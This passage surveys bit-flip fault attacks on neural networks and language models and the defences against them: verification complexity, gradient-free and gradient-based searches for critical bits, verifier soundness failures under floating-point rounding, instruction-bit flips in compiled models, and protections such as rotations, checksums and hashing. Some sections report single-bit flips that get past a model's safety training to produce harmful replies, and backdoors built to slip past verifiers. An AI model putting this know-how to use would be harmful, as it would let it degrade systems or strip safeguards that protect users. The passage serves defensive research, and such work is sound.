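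This argument requires the same weight to be used more than once. If the two neurons have separate weights, each between 0.9 and 1.1, the first neuron's output h can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, and the second neuron's output can be anything from 0.9h to 1.1h. Both conditions are linear, and neither contains the unknown weights. The same step works for every weight that follows a ReLU, because h is never negative, and a binary variable can handle inputs of either sign. A MILP can therefore decide exactly whether a fully connected network with interval weights is safe for every input in a region, so this problem is in co-NP.

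Unless the two classes are equal, Wurm's result must therefore depend on unknown weights that appear in several places, as in a convolutional network. Weights also repeat when one corruption has to break several inputs at once, because the analyst then needs a copy of the network for each input. Bit flips avoid the problem even with shared weights, because each flip has a yes-or-no variable that every copy of the weight uses, and the inequalities for δh remain exact.

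Wurm also cites two related results. Soltanalian showed that adding small random errors to every weight beforehand doesn't make exact verification fast on average, under a standard assumption about NP. So the hardness doesn't depend on a few carefully constructed networks. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer studied networks that compute with fixed-width numbers and showed that verification is PSPACE-complete when the conditions are about individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take a very long time.

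Detecting a backdoor is probably harder than ordinary verification. Wurm asks whether some trigger, with pixel values from a fixed finite list, makes the network assign every input containing it to the attacker's class. This problem is one level above ordinary verification in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP and co-NP. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no method can always solve the problem with a moderate number of calls to an ordinary verifier.

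## Searching large language models without a guarantee

Researchers search for harmful bit flips in models with billions of weights using heuristics, which can find a harmful corruption but cannot show that none exists. They estimate how much damage each flip would do, run the model with each of the flips estimated to be most damaging, and keep the one that does the most damage.

Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba, has about 237 billion bits in its weights. One search uses a score to choose 100 of them to test, which takes about 13 minutes on a single graphics card. The search can miss harmful bits because it never tests those that score too low.

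### Scoring bits with the gradient

Most scores use the gradient, which a computer can calculate for every weight at once in about the time a few ordinary runs take. Multiplying a weight's gradient by the change a flip would make to that weight estimates the flip's effect. In the small network with the input (1, 1), flipping the leading bit of either output weight from hidden neuron 2 lowers the margin by an estimated 8/7. The largest estimated fall for any other flip is about 0.11, so testing the two top-scoring flips finds both critical bits.

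Gradients are less useful for finding combinations of flips. Suppose an integrity check protects those two output weights, and the search makes the best remaining flip, recalculates the gradient and repeats. It flips the leading bit of one weight into hidden neuron 2, then the leading bit of the other, which switches the neuron off and makes the classes tie. Both hidden neurons now output 0, so every gradient is 0 and the search can't continue. It never finds the two pairs of flips in hidden neuron 1 that make class 2 win, because that neuron's gradients were 0 from the start.

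Rakin, He and Fan introduced progressive bit search in 2019. In each layer, it flips the bits with the highest gradient scores and measures the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, on a small batch of examples. It keeps the flip that raises the loss most across all layers, then recalculates the gradients and searches for the next one.

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, list its results on image networks. It removed 99.8% of MobileNet-V2's accuracy with three flips, 99.7% of ResNet-50's with five, and 90.9% of a vision transformer's with ten. These numbers are rough because the paper is inconsistent. Its text gives 11 flips for ResNet-50, and it presents the same figures as results for 8-bit networks in one place and for full-precision networks in another.

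### Shrinking a harmful set

According to the abstract of *AttentionBreaker* (2024), recalculating gradients after every flip takes too much time and memory in large language models. *AttentionBreaker* instead starts with a large set of flips that wrecks the model, then looks for a small subset that is still harmful. To build the large set, it scores each weight by a mix of its gradient and size, and ranks the layers by how much damage flipping their top-scoring weights can do.

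An evolutionary search then reduces the set of bit flips. It randomly alters and combines candidate subsets, keeping those that do enough damage with fewer flips. For Llama-3-8B with 8-bit weights, this cut 5,872 flips to three. Those three lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 67.3% to 0%.

This approach can find flips that are harmful only in combination. In the small network, the weights into hidden neuron 1 have gradients of 0, but their size still gives them a positive score. If both are in the starting set, the evolutionary search can keep the pair, but it can't recover a bit that the scoring left out.

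### Choosing flips by the size of the weight

Galil and colleagues dispense with both data and gradients. Training brings the average gradient close to 0, so they base their score on the curvature H, which measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. In a floating-point format, flipping the sign bit of a weight w changes it by 2w, and the loss rises by about

½ × H × (2w)² = 2Hw²

If H is similar for all the weights in a layer, flipping the signs of the largest weights does the most damage. The Deep Neural Lesion (DNL) method therefore flips those weights, usually in the first few layers, because errors there pass through more of the network. A variant called 1P-DNL adds a gradient term computed from one run on random input.

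Galil and colleagues tested three floating-point language models on 50 maths questions. Flipping the signs of two weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its accuracy from 78% to 0% and made it repeat one sentence over and over. The two weights were in different experts, the subnetworks that make up part of the model. Each token passes through only a few of the many experts, which might have been expected to limit the damage from a corrupted weight.

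The best layers to search varied between models. In Qwen3-4B, 30 flips in the first five blocks removed only 2.3% of the accuracy, while 14 flips chosen from the whole model removed all of it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, DNL needed seven flips instead of two when it searched the whole model. An analyst who tried only one setting could badly underestimate the danger to either model.

Random sign flips did much less harm. Qwen3-4B still scored 80% after 100 of them, compared with 86% when intact. But one well-chosen flip of a top exponent bit in the first five blocks reduced each of the three models' scores to 0%, and even a single random one reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 6%.

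Ranking weights by size makes less sense for quantized networks, where flipping a weight's leading bit changes it by the same amount as for any other weight in the layer. The critical bits of the small network are in its two smallest weights, which DNL would try last.

*Invisible Hands* (2025) describes GDF, another search that doesn't use gradients. GDF uses one index to find the layer most sensitive to corruption and a second to choose weights in that layer. Because the selection doesn't depend on a particular task, an attacker can reuse the bit locations without knowing what the model is used for.

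### Finding one flip that is enough

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, looked for single flips that wreck a language model without giving any weight an unusual value. Their score for a weight is

|gradient| × (largest change from one allowed flip)

A flip is allowed only if the new value stays between the smallest and largest weights in the same layer. Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, and one of them is 0.5 in the 16-bit float format. Flipping the top exponent bit would make it 32,768, which is out of range. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, a change of 1, which is the largest change any allowed flip can make. The weight's score is therefore the absolute value of its gradient.

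The search needs only the 100 weights with the highest scores. No allowed flip can move a weight by more than the width of its layer's range, so the gradient times that width is an upper limit on the score. The program goes through each layer's weights from the largest gradient to the smallest, and moves to the next layer once this limit falls below the 100th-best score so far. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of score calculations from 14.8 billion to 15,569 without losing any of the top 100. The program then tests each candidate flip on 100 questions.

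The guarantee applies only to the scores, not to the damage. In the small network, both critical flips break the range rule because they produce −8 and 7, and the integers in the output layer run from −7 to 6. The score also ignores direction, so for the input (1, 1) the list would begin with two flips that raise the margin. SBFA would find neither of the network's two critical bits.

It did far better on language models. Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU and on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a flip as critical if it pushed accuracy below random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2. With bfloat16 weights, one flip reduced every model's accuracy to 0% on both tests.

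For 8-bit models, the number of flips needed depended on which numbers the search could change. When it could flip bits only in the 8-bit weights, it found a single critical flip in 11 of 14 cases. The exceptions were Qwen3-4B on SST-2, which took three flips, and Gemma-3-12B, which took five on MMLU and seven on SST-2. When the search could also change the numbers that stay in floating point, such as biases and normalization weights, one flip was enough in all 14 cases, so considering only flips in the 8-bit weights would have made Gemma-3-12B look much safer than it is.

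The next table compares several searches. Guo and colleagues reran progressive bit search themselves and took the AttentionBreaker results from the original paper.

| Search | Model and number format | Test | Flips | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 8-bit | MMLU | 3 | 0% |
| AttentionBreaker | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 8-bit | MMLU | 3 | 0% |
| SBFA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 8-bit | MMLU | 1 | 0% |
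| Progressive bit search | Phi-3-mini, 8-bit | MMLU | 2 | 23% |
| AttentionBreaker | Phi-3-mini, 8-bit | MMLU | 4 | 0% |
| SBFA | Phi-3-mini, 8-bit | MMLU | 1 | 0% |
| DNL | Qwen3-30B-A3B, floating point | Maths | 2 | 0% |
| DNL | Qwen3-4B, floating point | Maths | 14 | 0% |
| 1P-DNL | Qwen3-4B, floating point | Maths | 4 | 4% |
| DNL | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, floating point | Maths | 32 | 0% |
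| 1P-DNL | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, floating point | Maths | 17 | 0% |

The comparison with AttentionBreaker may favour SBFA, because SBFA could also flip bits in the numbers that these 8-bit models keep in floating point. However, SBFA still found a critical single flip in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when limited to the 8-bit weights.

A score of 0% is worse than guessing and probably means that the model no longer answers in the required form. Flips that Guo and colleagues selected on MMLU also reduced the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to 0% on SST-2 and on a set of maths problems. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, the two models still scored 32% and 41%, above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The flips therefore reduce accuracy on other tasks too, but the size of the drop depends partly on the scoring method.

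Guo and colleagues also compare models by the number of critical single flips found, such as 15 for Qwen3-4B and 40 for Qwen3-14B with bfloat16 weights on MMLU. These counts are a poor measure of vulnerability because the search tests only 100 candidates at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the critical bits were in one weight matrix in an early layer. A second search that excluded this matrix found 18 critical flips elsewhere, so protecting only the bits found first would have left the model exposed.

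### Single flips and harmful replies

Yan and colleagues claim to have found single bit flips that cause factual errors, weaken reasoning or produce harmful replies in Qwen and DeepSeek models stored in a common quantized file format. Their tool, BitSifter, scores a bit by how much flipping it changes the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over sample prompts. It then filters the candidates by gradient, tests them on 100 prompts that contain words such as "leak" and "privilege", and keeps five bits for each kind of failure.

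According to the paper, flipping the five bits chosen to produce harmful replies got past the model's safety training in 91.2% of samples. Average accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips. Guo and colleagues note in *TFL* that another attack, PrisonBreak, used up to 24 flips to obtain harmful content.

The evidence for the one-flip claim is weak. The set-up description mentions "500-bit flip units", so it is unclear whether each test changed only one bit. The text links weaker reasoning mainly to the output layer, but the table gives that figure for the feedforward layers. Calculating the first score also requires running the model with the flip in place. A small sample of prompts shortens each test but doesn't reduce the number of bits to test, and the paper doesn't explain how BitSifter tests billions of them.

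### Five searches on the same three models

Most of these searches look for a set of flips to make together. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of flipping each chosen bit alone. They took the top 64 bits from each of five searches on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. For each test they restored the original model, converted one block of weights to 8-bit integers, flipped one bit and converted the block back. The rest of the model stayed in bfloat16.

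They measured accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions. For each search, the table shows how many of the 64 bits removed at least 10% of the model's original accuracy and, in brackets, how many removed at least half.

| Search | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| 1P-DNL | 12 (0) | 0 (0) | 13 (12) |
| GDF | 5 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 (1) | 0 (0) | 63 (62) |
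| Progressive bit search | 4 (0) | 5 (3) | 45 (44) |

AttentionBreaker was the most successful search on Mistral but found nothing on Gemma. Progressive bit search found three single flips that halved Gemma's accuracy, so someone who used only AttentionBreaker might have wrongly concluded that Gemma withstands single flips. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in unusually large activations might explain part of Gemma's resistance, but they did not test this.

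The number of flips that halved accuracy understates the damage to Llama. Of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits, 61 raised the model's perplexity from 8.4 to above 1,000, but only one halved its accuracy. The intact model answered 47.1% of the questions correctly, so a fall to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, is a relative drop of 47%. A flip that destroyed all the model's knowledge would therefore usually not halve its accuracy. Gemma and Mistral had higher intact scores, so for them a fall to 25% is a drop of more than half.

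The scoring method also understates the damage. With 60 of those 64 bits, at least 90% of the model's first tokens were not one of the letters A to D, so a user would rarely have seen an answer. Accuracy could stay near 25% only if the test compared the scores of the four letters and ignored every other token.

DNL may have done poorly because of the number format, since its ranking by size suits floating-point sign flips. The test may also understate the effectiveness of progressive bit search, because that method chooses each flip with the earlier ones still in place, and its later flips could be harmful only in combination. The table therefore compares single flips and does not rank the full attacks as designed.

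### Repeated outputs and vision-language models

Many flips made a model give the same output to different questions. With 53 of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits on Llama, and 32 on Mistral, one string made up more than half of the outputs. That string was often a line break or a blank. None of AttentionBreaker's bits had this effect on Gemma.

Repetition and lost accuracy didn't always occur together. At least 14 of the bits that progressive bit search chose for Llama made one output dominate while removing less than 10% of the accuracy, and most of these favoured the letter A. The paper doesn't say how often the intact model chose A, so some of these flips may only have pushed A's share slightly past half. On Mistral, at least 31 of the bits from the same search halved the accuracy without making any one output dominate, so a monitor that checks only for repeated text would miss them.

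Without searching again, Wang and colleagues then flipped the same bits in nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images and each contain one of the three language models or a retrained version of it. Each of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits for Llama at least halved the accuracy of all three models built on Llama. For the Mistral-based models, 62 or 63 bits did so, depending on the model. In the Gemma-based models, only bits from progressive bit search did this much damage, five or six in each model.

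The rise from one bit to 64 on Llama fits the guessing explanation. The image questions were open-ended, so a broken model could not score 25% by choosing a letter at random. The transfer also means an attacker can search a public language model and use the result against a product built on it without seeing that product's weights.

### How far apart the bounds are

If a search finds a bit flip that breaks a model and a test confirms it, the model is vulnerable under the corruption model used in the test, though real hardware may not be able to flip that bit. A search that finds no such flip is only weak evidence that the model is safe. A gradient search made 500 sign flips in Qwen-1.8B, a 32-bit model, and left its accuracy on SST-2 at 94%, but SBFA later reduced the same model's accuracy to 0% with one flip.

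Each harmful corruption found by a search gives a lower bound on the worst damage that the allowed corruptions can do, while a sound method gives an upper bound. In the small network, enumeration gives both, because it shows that the worst single flip takes the margin to exactly −1. The two bounds also meet for the seven bfloat16 models in *SBFA*, because one flip reduced accuracy on the 100 questions tested to 0%, the lowest possible value. Showing that these models are unsafe against one chosen flip therefore doesn't require a verifier.

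The gap matters for models that a search fails to break. If bits can be flipped only in the 8-bit weights of Gemma-3-12B, the smallest number of flips that takes MMLU accuracy below guessing is between one and five. The upper bound comes from an actual attack that used five flips, and the lower bound of one holds for any model that works when intact. Raising the lower bound to two would require showing that no single flip is enough.

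The number of harmful bits is even less certain. The five searches tested at most 320 bits of Gemma-2-2B and found three that halved its accuracy. Even if three million random flips did no such harm, the 3/n rule would still allow about 16,000 harmful bits in a model with 2 billion 8-bit weights.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed the gap mainly by finding stronger attacks, such as one that needs a single flip where AttentionBreaker needed three. Neither *SBFA* nor the comparison by Wang and colleagues attempts an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues obtained exact verdicts only for networks of up to about 130,000 parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of Gemma-2-2B. The proofs by Liu and colleagues cover transformers, but only small ones, and concern changes to activations.

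For a fixed list of prompts, enumeration can still give an exact answer for the output matrix, which turns a language model's last activations into a score for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this matrix has about 525 million weights. The shortcut for output weights applies, so testing each flip takes a multiplication and a comparison at each step of a reply instead of a full run of the model. The shortcut doesn't work if the model also uses the matrix to look up input tokens, because a flip would then change the activations too. It also doesn't work for the billions of weights in earlier layers, where SBFA found many of its critical bits.

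## Checking the result against the deployed system and acting on it

Verifiers and searches work on a description of the network (a file of weights, a list of operations and some assumptions about arithmetic), while the deployed system is a particular program running on a particular chip. An analyst can repeat a harmful bit flip on that system to see whether it does harm there, but for a verdict of "safe" the analyst has to check that the proof's assumptions hold on that system.

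### Rounding on the deployed system

Most verifiers prove statements about exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round after nearly every operation. With 32-bit floats, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. With 64-bit floats it gives 1. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats, so the order of operations can also change the result. The order in which software adds a long sum depends on the chip, the library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), and on parallel hardware it can vary from run to run.

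Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) turned this into an attack on verifiers in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built neurons that compute sums like these and used them to switch on a backdoor in a digit-recognition network. One version scored 98.11% with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics card, scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

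They then ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the best hidden of the three that depended on order, although the latter never switched on in the eight set-ups the researchers tried. One of the verifiers was DeepPoly, the basis of BFAVerifier's first stage.

An attacker designed these networks, so they show that a proof can fail without showing how often it fails for ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, has evidence on both cases. He studied a certifier that declares an input safe if

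margin > L × ε

where ε is the largest allowed change to the input and L limits how fast the margin can change. The certifier computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Murray still found inputs that refute its certificates for three ordinary networks, but only for ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit floats, the failures began at around 4 × 10⁻⁴. At the values of ε that researchers normally use, such as 0.3 for digits, his search refuted no certificate for a test image.

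He then tampered with the digit network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the computer loses digits when it rounds numbers that large. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classifies differently. In a network for small colour photographs, the same change produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

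A bit flip could have a similar effect. Suppose a corrupted neuron adds 2²⁴ to both scores of the small network for the input (1, 1). The exact margin is still 1/7, so a verifier using exact arithmetic would find the flip harmless. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, both scores round to 2²⁴, so the classes tie.

Murray repairs the certifier by calculating the most that rounding could change the margin at any point within ε of the input, then requiring the margin to exceed L × ε by at least that amount. The new check rejects every certificate he had refuted and few others, except on the photograph network. Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation is also safe if it exactly matches the deployed program's precision, rounding and order of operations. This requires the program to always use the same order. Enumeration avoids the problem if the analyst runs it on the deployed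 system.

### Gaps between the analysis and the claim

Rounding is not the only possible difference between the verified network and the deployed one. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TORCHLEAN* that engineers usually export a network to another file format before they verify it, and the export can miss parts of the program that did not run during the conversion. The two versions may also pad images or otherwise prepare the input differently. The proof is then correct for a network other than the deployed one. George and colleagues avoid the export by defining the network once, in a language for machine-checked proofs, and using that definition both to run and to verify it. The proof still does not cover the fast code for graphics cards.

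Other gaps come from what the analyst chose to cover. Most of them leave traces that another person can look for:

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The exported network differs from the running one | The two give different scores for the same inputs |
| The analyst tried only a sample of the weights | The number of corruptions tried is below the total from the counting formula |
| Scales, biases or normalization weights are missing | The bits covered add up to less than the size of the model in memory |
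| Timeouts count as safe | The share of "safe" verdicts rises when the time limit is shorter |
| The analysis covers only a few inputs | Flips that it cleared turn out to be harmful on new inputs |

If a verifier proves that no allowed flip changes the answer for any of 20 randomly chosen images, the analyst can be 95% confident only that an allowed flip could change the answer for at most 14% of all images.

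### When the flip hits the program

Some compilers turn a network into a stand-alone program, with the weights in one part of memory and the instructions for multiplying and adding them in another. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) flipped bits in the instructions, not the weights. They compiled four image classifiers and one image generator into 16 programs, using two popular compilers, TVM and Glow.

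They flipped nearly every instruction bit, one at a time. For the classifiers, they counted a flip as harmful if it reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing without crashing the program. On average, about 17,000 of each program's instruction bits (2%) were harmful. Quantizing the weights did not remove the danger, since the quantized version of ResNet50 had 15,846 harmful bits, compared with 8,091 in the full-precision version trained on the same photographs.

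In one case the researchers analyzed, the flip split an instruction into two unrelated ones. The original instruction helped compute where each parallel thread should store its share of a layer's results. Without it, all the threads wrote to the same place.

The full-precision ResNet50 has about 750 million bits of weights but only 311,808 bits of instructions in this program. An analyst can therefore try every instruction bit even when there are far too many weights to enumerate.

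An attacker doesn't need to know the weights either. Chen and colleagues trained ten networks with the victim's structure on random noise, compiled them, and kept the bits that were harmful in all ten compiled programs. About 70% of these bits were also harmful in the victim, compared with about 2% of randomly chosen bits. They used Rowhammer on ordinary DDR4 memory to attack nine programs five times each. The first flip was enough in 71% of the 45 attacks, and three flips were enough in 96%. A search that covers only weights would find none of these bits, and a checksum on the weights would not detect the flips.

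### What a report should state

Another person can judge the result of a corruption search if the report states:

1. the exact weights, program, number formats, library, chip and batch size, for both the analysis and the deployed system;
2. which stored values could change, how many at once, to what, and for how long;
3. the attack goal, including how it treats ties and "not a number";
4. which inputs it covers, how the analyst chose them, and how the intact network does on them;
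5. the number of allowed corruptions, and how many of them were safe, harmful, undecided or never tried;
6. whether the method can prove safety or only find attacks;
7. which results the analyst repeated on the deployed system.

A hypothetical manufacturer claims, "Verification shows that our 8-bit pedestrian detector is 99.6% secure against bit flips." When asked for details, the manufacturer explains that the network has 250,000 weights and that the engineers chose 10,000 of them at random. For each one, a verifier checked whether any single flip could make the network miss a person in any of 50 test images. It cleared 9,960 weights, found a harmful flip in 12 and ran out of time on 28. The analysis left out biases and scales. It used 64-bit arithmetic on a server, whereas the product runs a compiled program with 16-bit arithmetic. Nobody repeated the harmful flips on the product.

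The 99.6% is the share of sampled weights that the verifier cleared, not the chance that an attack fails, because an attacker needs only one harmful flip. The sample covers one weight in 25, so the whole network probably has about 300 weights with a harmful flip, and the undecided cases could add as many as 700 more. A fair version of the claim would be: "A single chosen bit flip can make this network miss a pedestrian. We found such flips in 12 of 10,000 sampled weights and could not decide 28 others. We have not tested biases, scales or the compiled program." Repeating the 12 flips on the product would take little time and show whether the server analysis describes it well.

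### Protecting part of the memory

If a verifier proves nearly all the parameters safe, protecting the rest takes little memory. In an aircraft network with about 270 undecided parameters, two extra copies of each take 540 bytes, or about 4% of the network's size. Storing the positions of the protected parameters takes about another 540 bytes, and that list needs protection too. But if 60% of the parameters were undecided, two extra copies of each would add 120% to the network's size.

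Abumandour chose which numbers to copy by their format instead of by proof. His software keeps three copies of the biases and other wide-format numbers in an 8-bit network, takes a majority vote whenever it reads them, and overwrites any copy that differs from the majority. This adds at most 8.2% to storage. On a simulated low-power processor, it increased running time by 0.3% on average and 1.4% at worst. With 32 random bit flips among these numbers in a speech network, accuracy fell by a tenth or more in every run without the copies and in 0.4% of runs with them.

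Those flips landed at random across the three copies. An attacker who knows the layout would target the same bit in two copies, and Abumandour's injection tests do not include that attack. The copies also do not protect the 8-bit weights, where SBFA found harmful single flips in language models.

For networks with 32-bit floats, Abumandour's software checks whether each weight lies within the network's normal range and resets the top exponent bit if it doesn't. In a network that detects faulty machines by sound, the share of parameters in which one bit flip could halve the accuracy fell from 31% to 0.3% with this check. The check added 2.5% to the running time on average across the networks tested. But it would miss the flips SBFA chooses, because they keep each weight within its layer's range.

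Error-correcting memory protects everything stored in it, including the instructions. In ordinary DDR4, it adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, an overhead of 12.5%. Repairing a flip takes slightly longer than reading correct data. Earlier work that Abumandour describes used this delay to find cells that flip, then flipped several in the same row. That attack and the triple flip that GPUThor caused show that error correction makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

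### Spreading out the damage

The damage from flipping a bit in a weight depends on the activation the weight multiplies. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied this in the small model OPT-125M with 8-bit weights. In each of 500 trials, they flipped each weight bit in the model's linear layers with probability 0.0003. The model's perplexity, normally about 25, rose above 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

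Each trial flipped about 200,000 bits, so the 5.2% failure rate is far higher than the risk from one random flip. Liu and Chen examined some of the failures and found single bits that could wreck the model. If bits like these caused all 26 failures, about 180 of the model's 680 million weight bits, or one in 4 million, are critical. The bits they traced were all in weights that multiply the same activation, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

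Their defence, Rotated Robustness, spreads such an activation over many positions before the weights multiply it. The basic step replaces two activations a and b with

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

The rotation first turns a 6 next to a 0 into two values of about 4.2. Repeating this step with larger and larger groups spreads the 6 over 4, 8 and eventually thousands of positions. After k rounds, each position holds 6/2^(k/2). The largest activations go through the most rounds. Engineers apply the matching rotation to the weights in advance, which keeps the layer's output the same in exact arithmetic, and then quantize the rotated weights.

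Spreading the damage helps only if each share is smaller than the margin, and the small network's two hidden positions are too few for that. For the input (1, 1), one step turns the hidden values 0 and 1 into 0.71 and −0.71. The integers in the output layer change from −7, 0, 6 and −1 to −7, −7, 5 and 7, with a new scale of about 0.10, and the margin is still 1/7. The worst single flip in this layer now takes the margin to −0.43 instead of −1, but the number of critical flips rises from two to four because all four weights now multiply a sizeable activation. Three more flips produce an exact tie, which rounding could break in favor of either class. A layer with 4,096 positions can divide a large activation by 64.

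In larger models, Rotated Robustness worked well against random flips. Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials on each of four models, at the same flip rate. Without a defence, between 0.1% and 3.4% of trials failed, depending on the model. With Rotated Robustness none failed, which by the 3/n rule is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Two other methods did equally well. QuaRot is a rotation designed to improve quantization, and FaR reroutes important connections through neurons that otherwise contribute little.

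Progressive bit search pushed eight unprotected models above a perplexity of 100 with 2 to 18 bit flips. When the same models were protected with Rotated Robustness, OPT-125M needed 79 flips to cross that threshold, a slightly larger model needed 99, and the other six stayed below it for all 100 flips in the test.

### Attackers who know the defence

Liu and Chen also asked how many flips an attacker who knows the defence would need to recreate the effect of a known harmful flip. They tested one such flip in each of three models and measured overhead on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics card. RADAR, the fourth defence in the table, stores a two-bit checksum for each group of 512 weights and disables any group that fails the check.

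| Defence | Extra storage | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time per generated token | Flips to recreate a one-flip failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.05% | 2% to 5% | −1% to 131% | 2 |
| FaR | 1.4% | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% | 1 to 6 |
| QuaRot | 0.02% to 0.10% | 14% to 68% | 4% to 15% | 2,714 to 12,341 |
| Rotated Robustness | 0.10% to 0.58% | 5% to 14% | 0.5% to 10% | 1,906 to 12,197 |

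The timings for RADAR and FaR come from Liu and Chen's own GPU versions, and Liu and Chen warn against treating these timings as the overheads the original designers reported.

Two flips are enough to get past RADAR because the second can cancel the first one's effect on the checksum. The large flip counts for the two rotations are less reassuring than they look, because they measure how hard it is to copy one particular failure and an attacker can look for another. For the protected OPT-125M, copying the failure took 1,906 flips, but progressive bit search pushed perplexity past 100 with 79. Liu and Chen say their figures are not a minimum for all attacks. Their tests also leave out scales, normalization weights, word embeddings and the data that describes the rotation, where a flip could send an activation to the wrong weights.

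### Checking every weight instead of searching

One possible objection is that hashing the weights makes this search unnecessary. Weights don't change in normal use, so a server can store a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably whenever the data changes. The server can recompute the hash regularly and reload the weights if it differs. Unlike RADAR's checksum, a good hash gives an attacker no practical way to cancel one bit flip with another.

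For weights on a server, the objection is largely right, but the operator still has to decide how often to check. When Liu and Chen ran RADAR on Qwen2.5-7B, checking all the weights for every generated token raised the time per token from about 36 to 80 milliseconds. Running a check that fast once a minute would take less than 0.1% of the server's time, though a cryptographic hash would probably be slower. However, a flip just after one check could affect about 1,700 generation steps before the next. That risk might be acceptable for a chat service, but less so for a collision-avoidance system, which may act on a single wrong answer.

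A hash of the weights doesn't protect the rest of the system, so it also has to cover the scales and the program's instructions. This adds little computation, because the instructions in Chen and colleagues' programs take up less than a megabyte. Activations are harder to check, because they are new for every input and the server has no correct value to compare them with. A checksum on the key-value cache doesn't help if a fault occurs during the calculation, because the server then computes a valid checksum for a wrong number. Limiting activations to their usual range removes only the largest errors, so an analyst still needs bounds or a search for activation faults.

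The two approaches can also be combined. In the aircraft network, a program could check the 270 undecided parameters before every answer and hash the whole network once a minute. Checking those 270 takes about 2% of the work of checking all 13,000. The hash catches flips in the cleared parameters before many accumulate, which matters because the verifier cleared them only for one corruption at a time.
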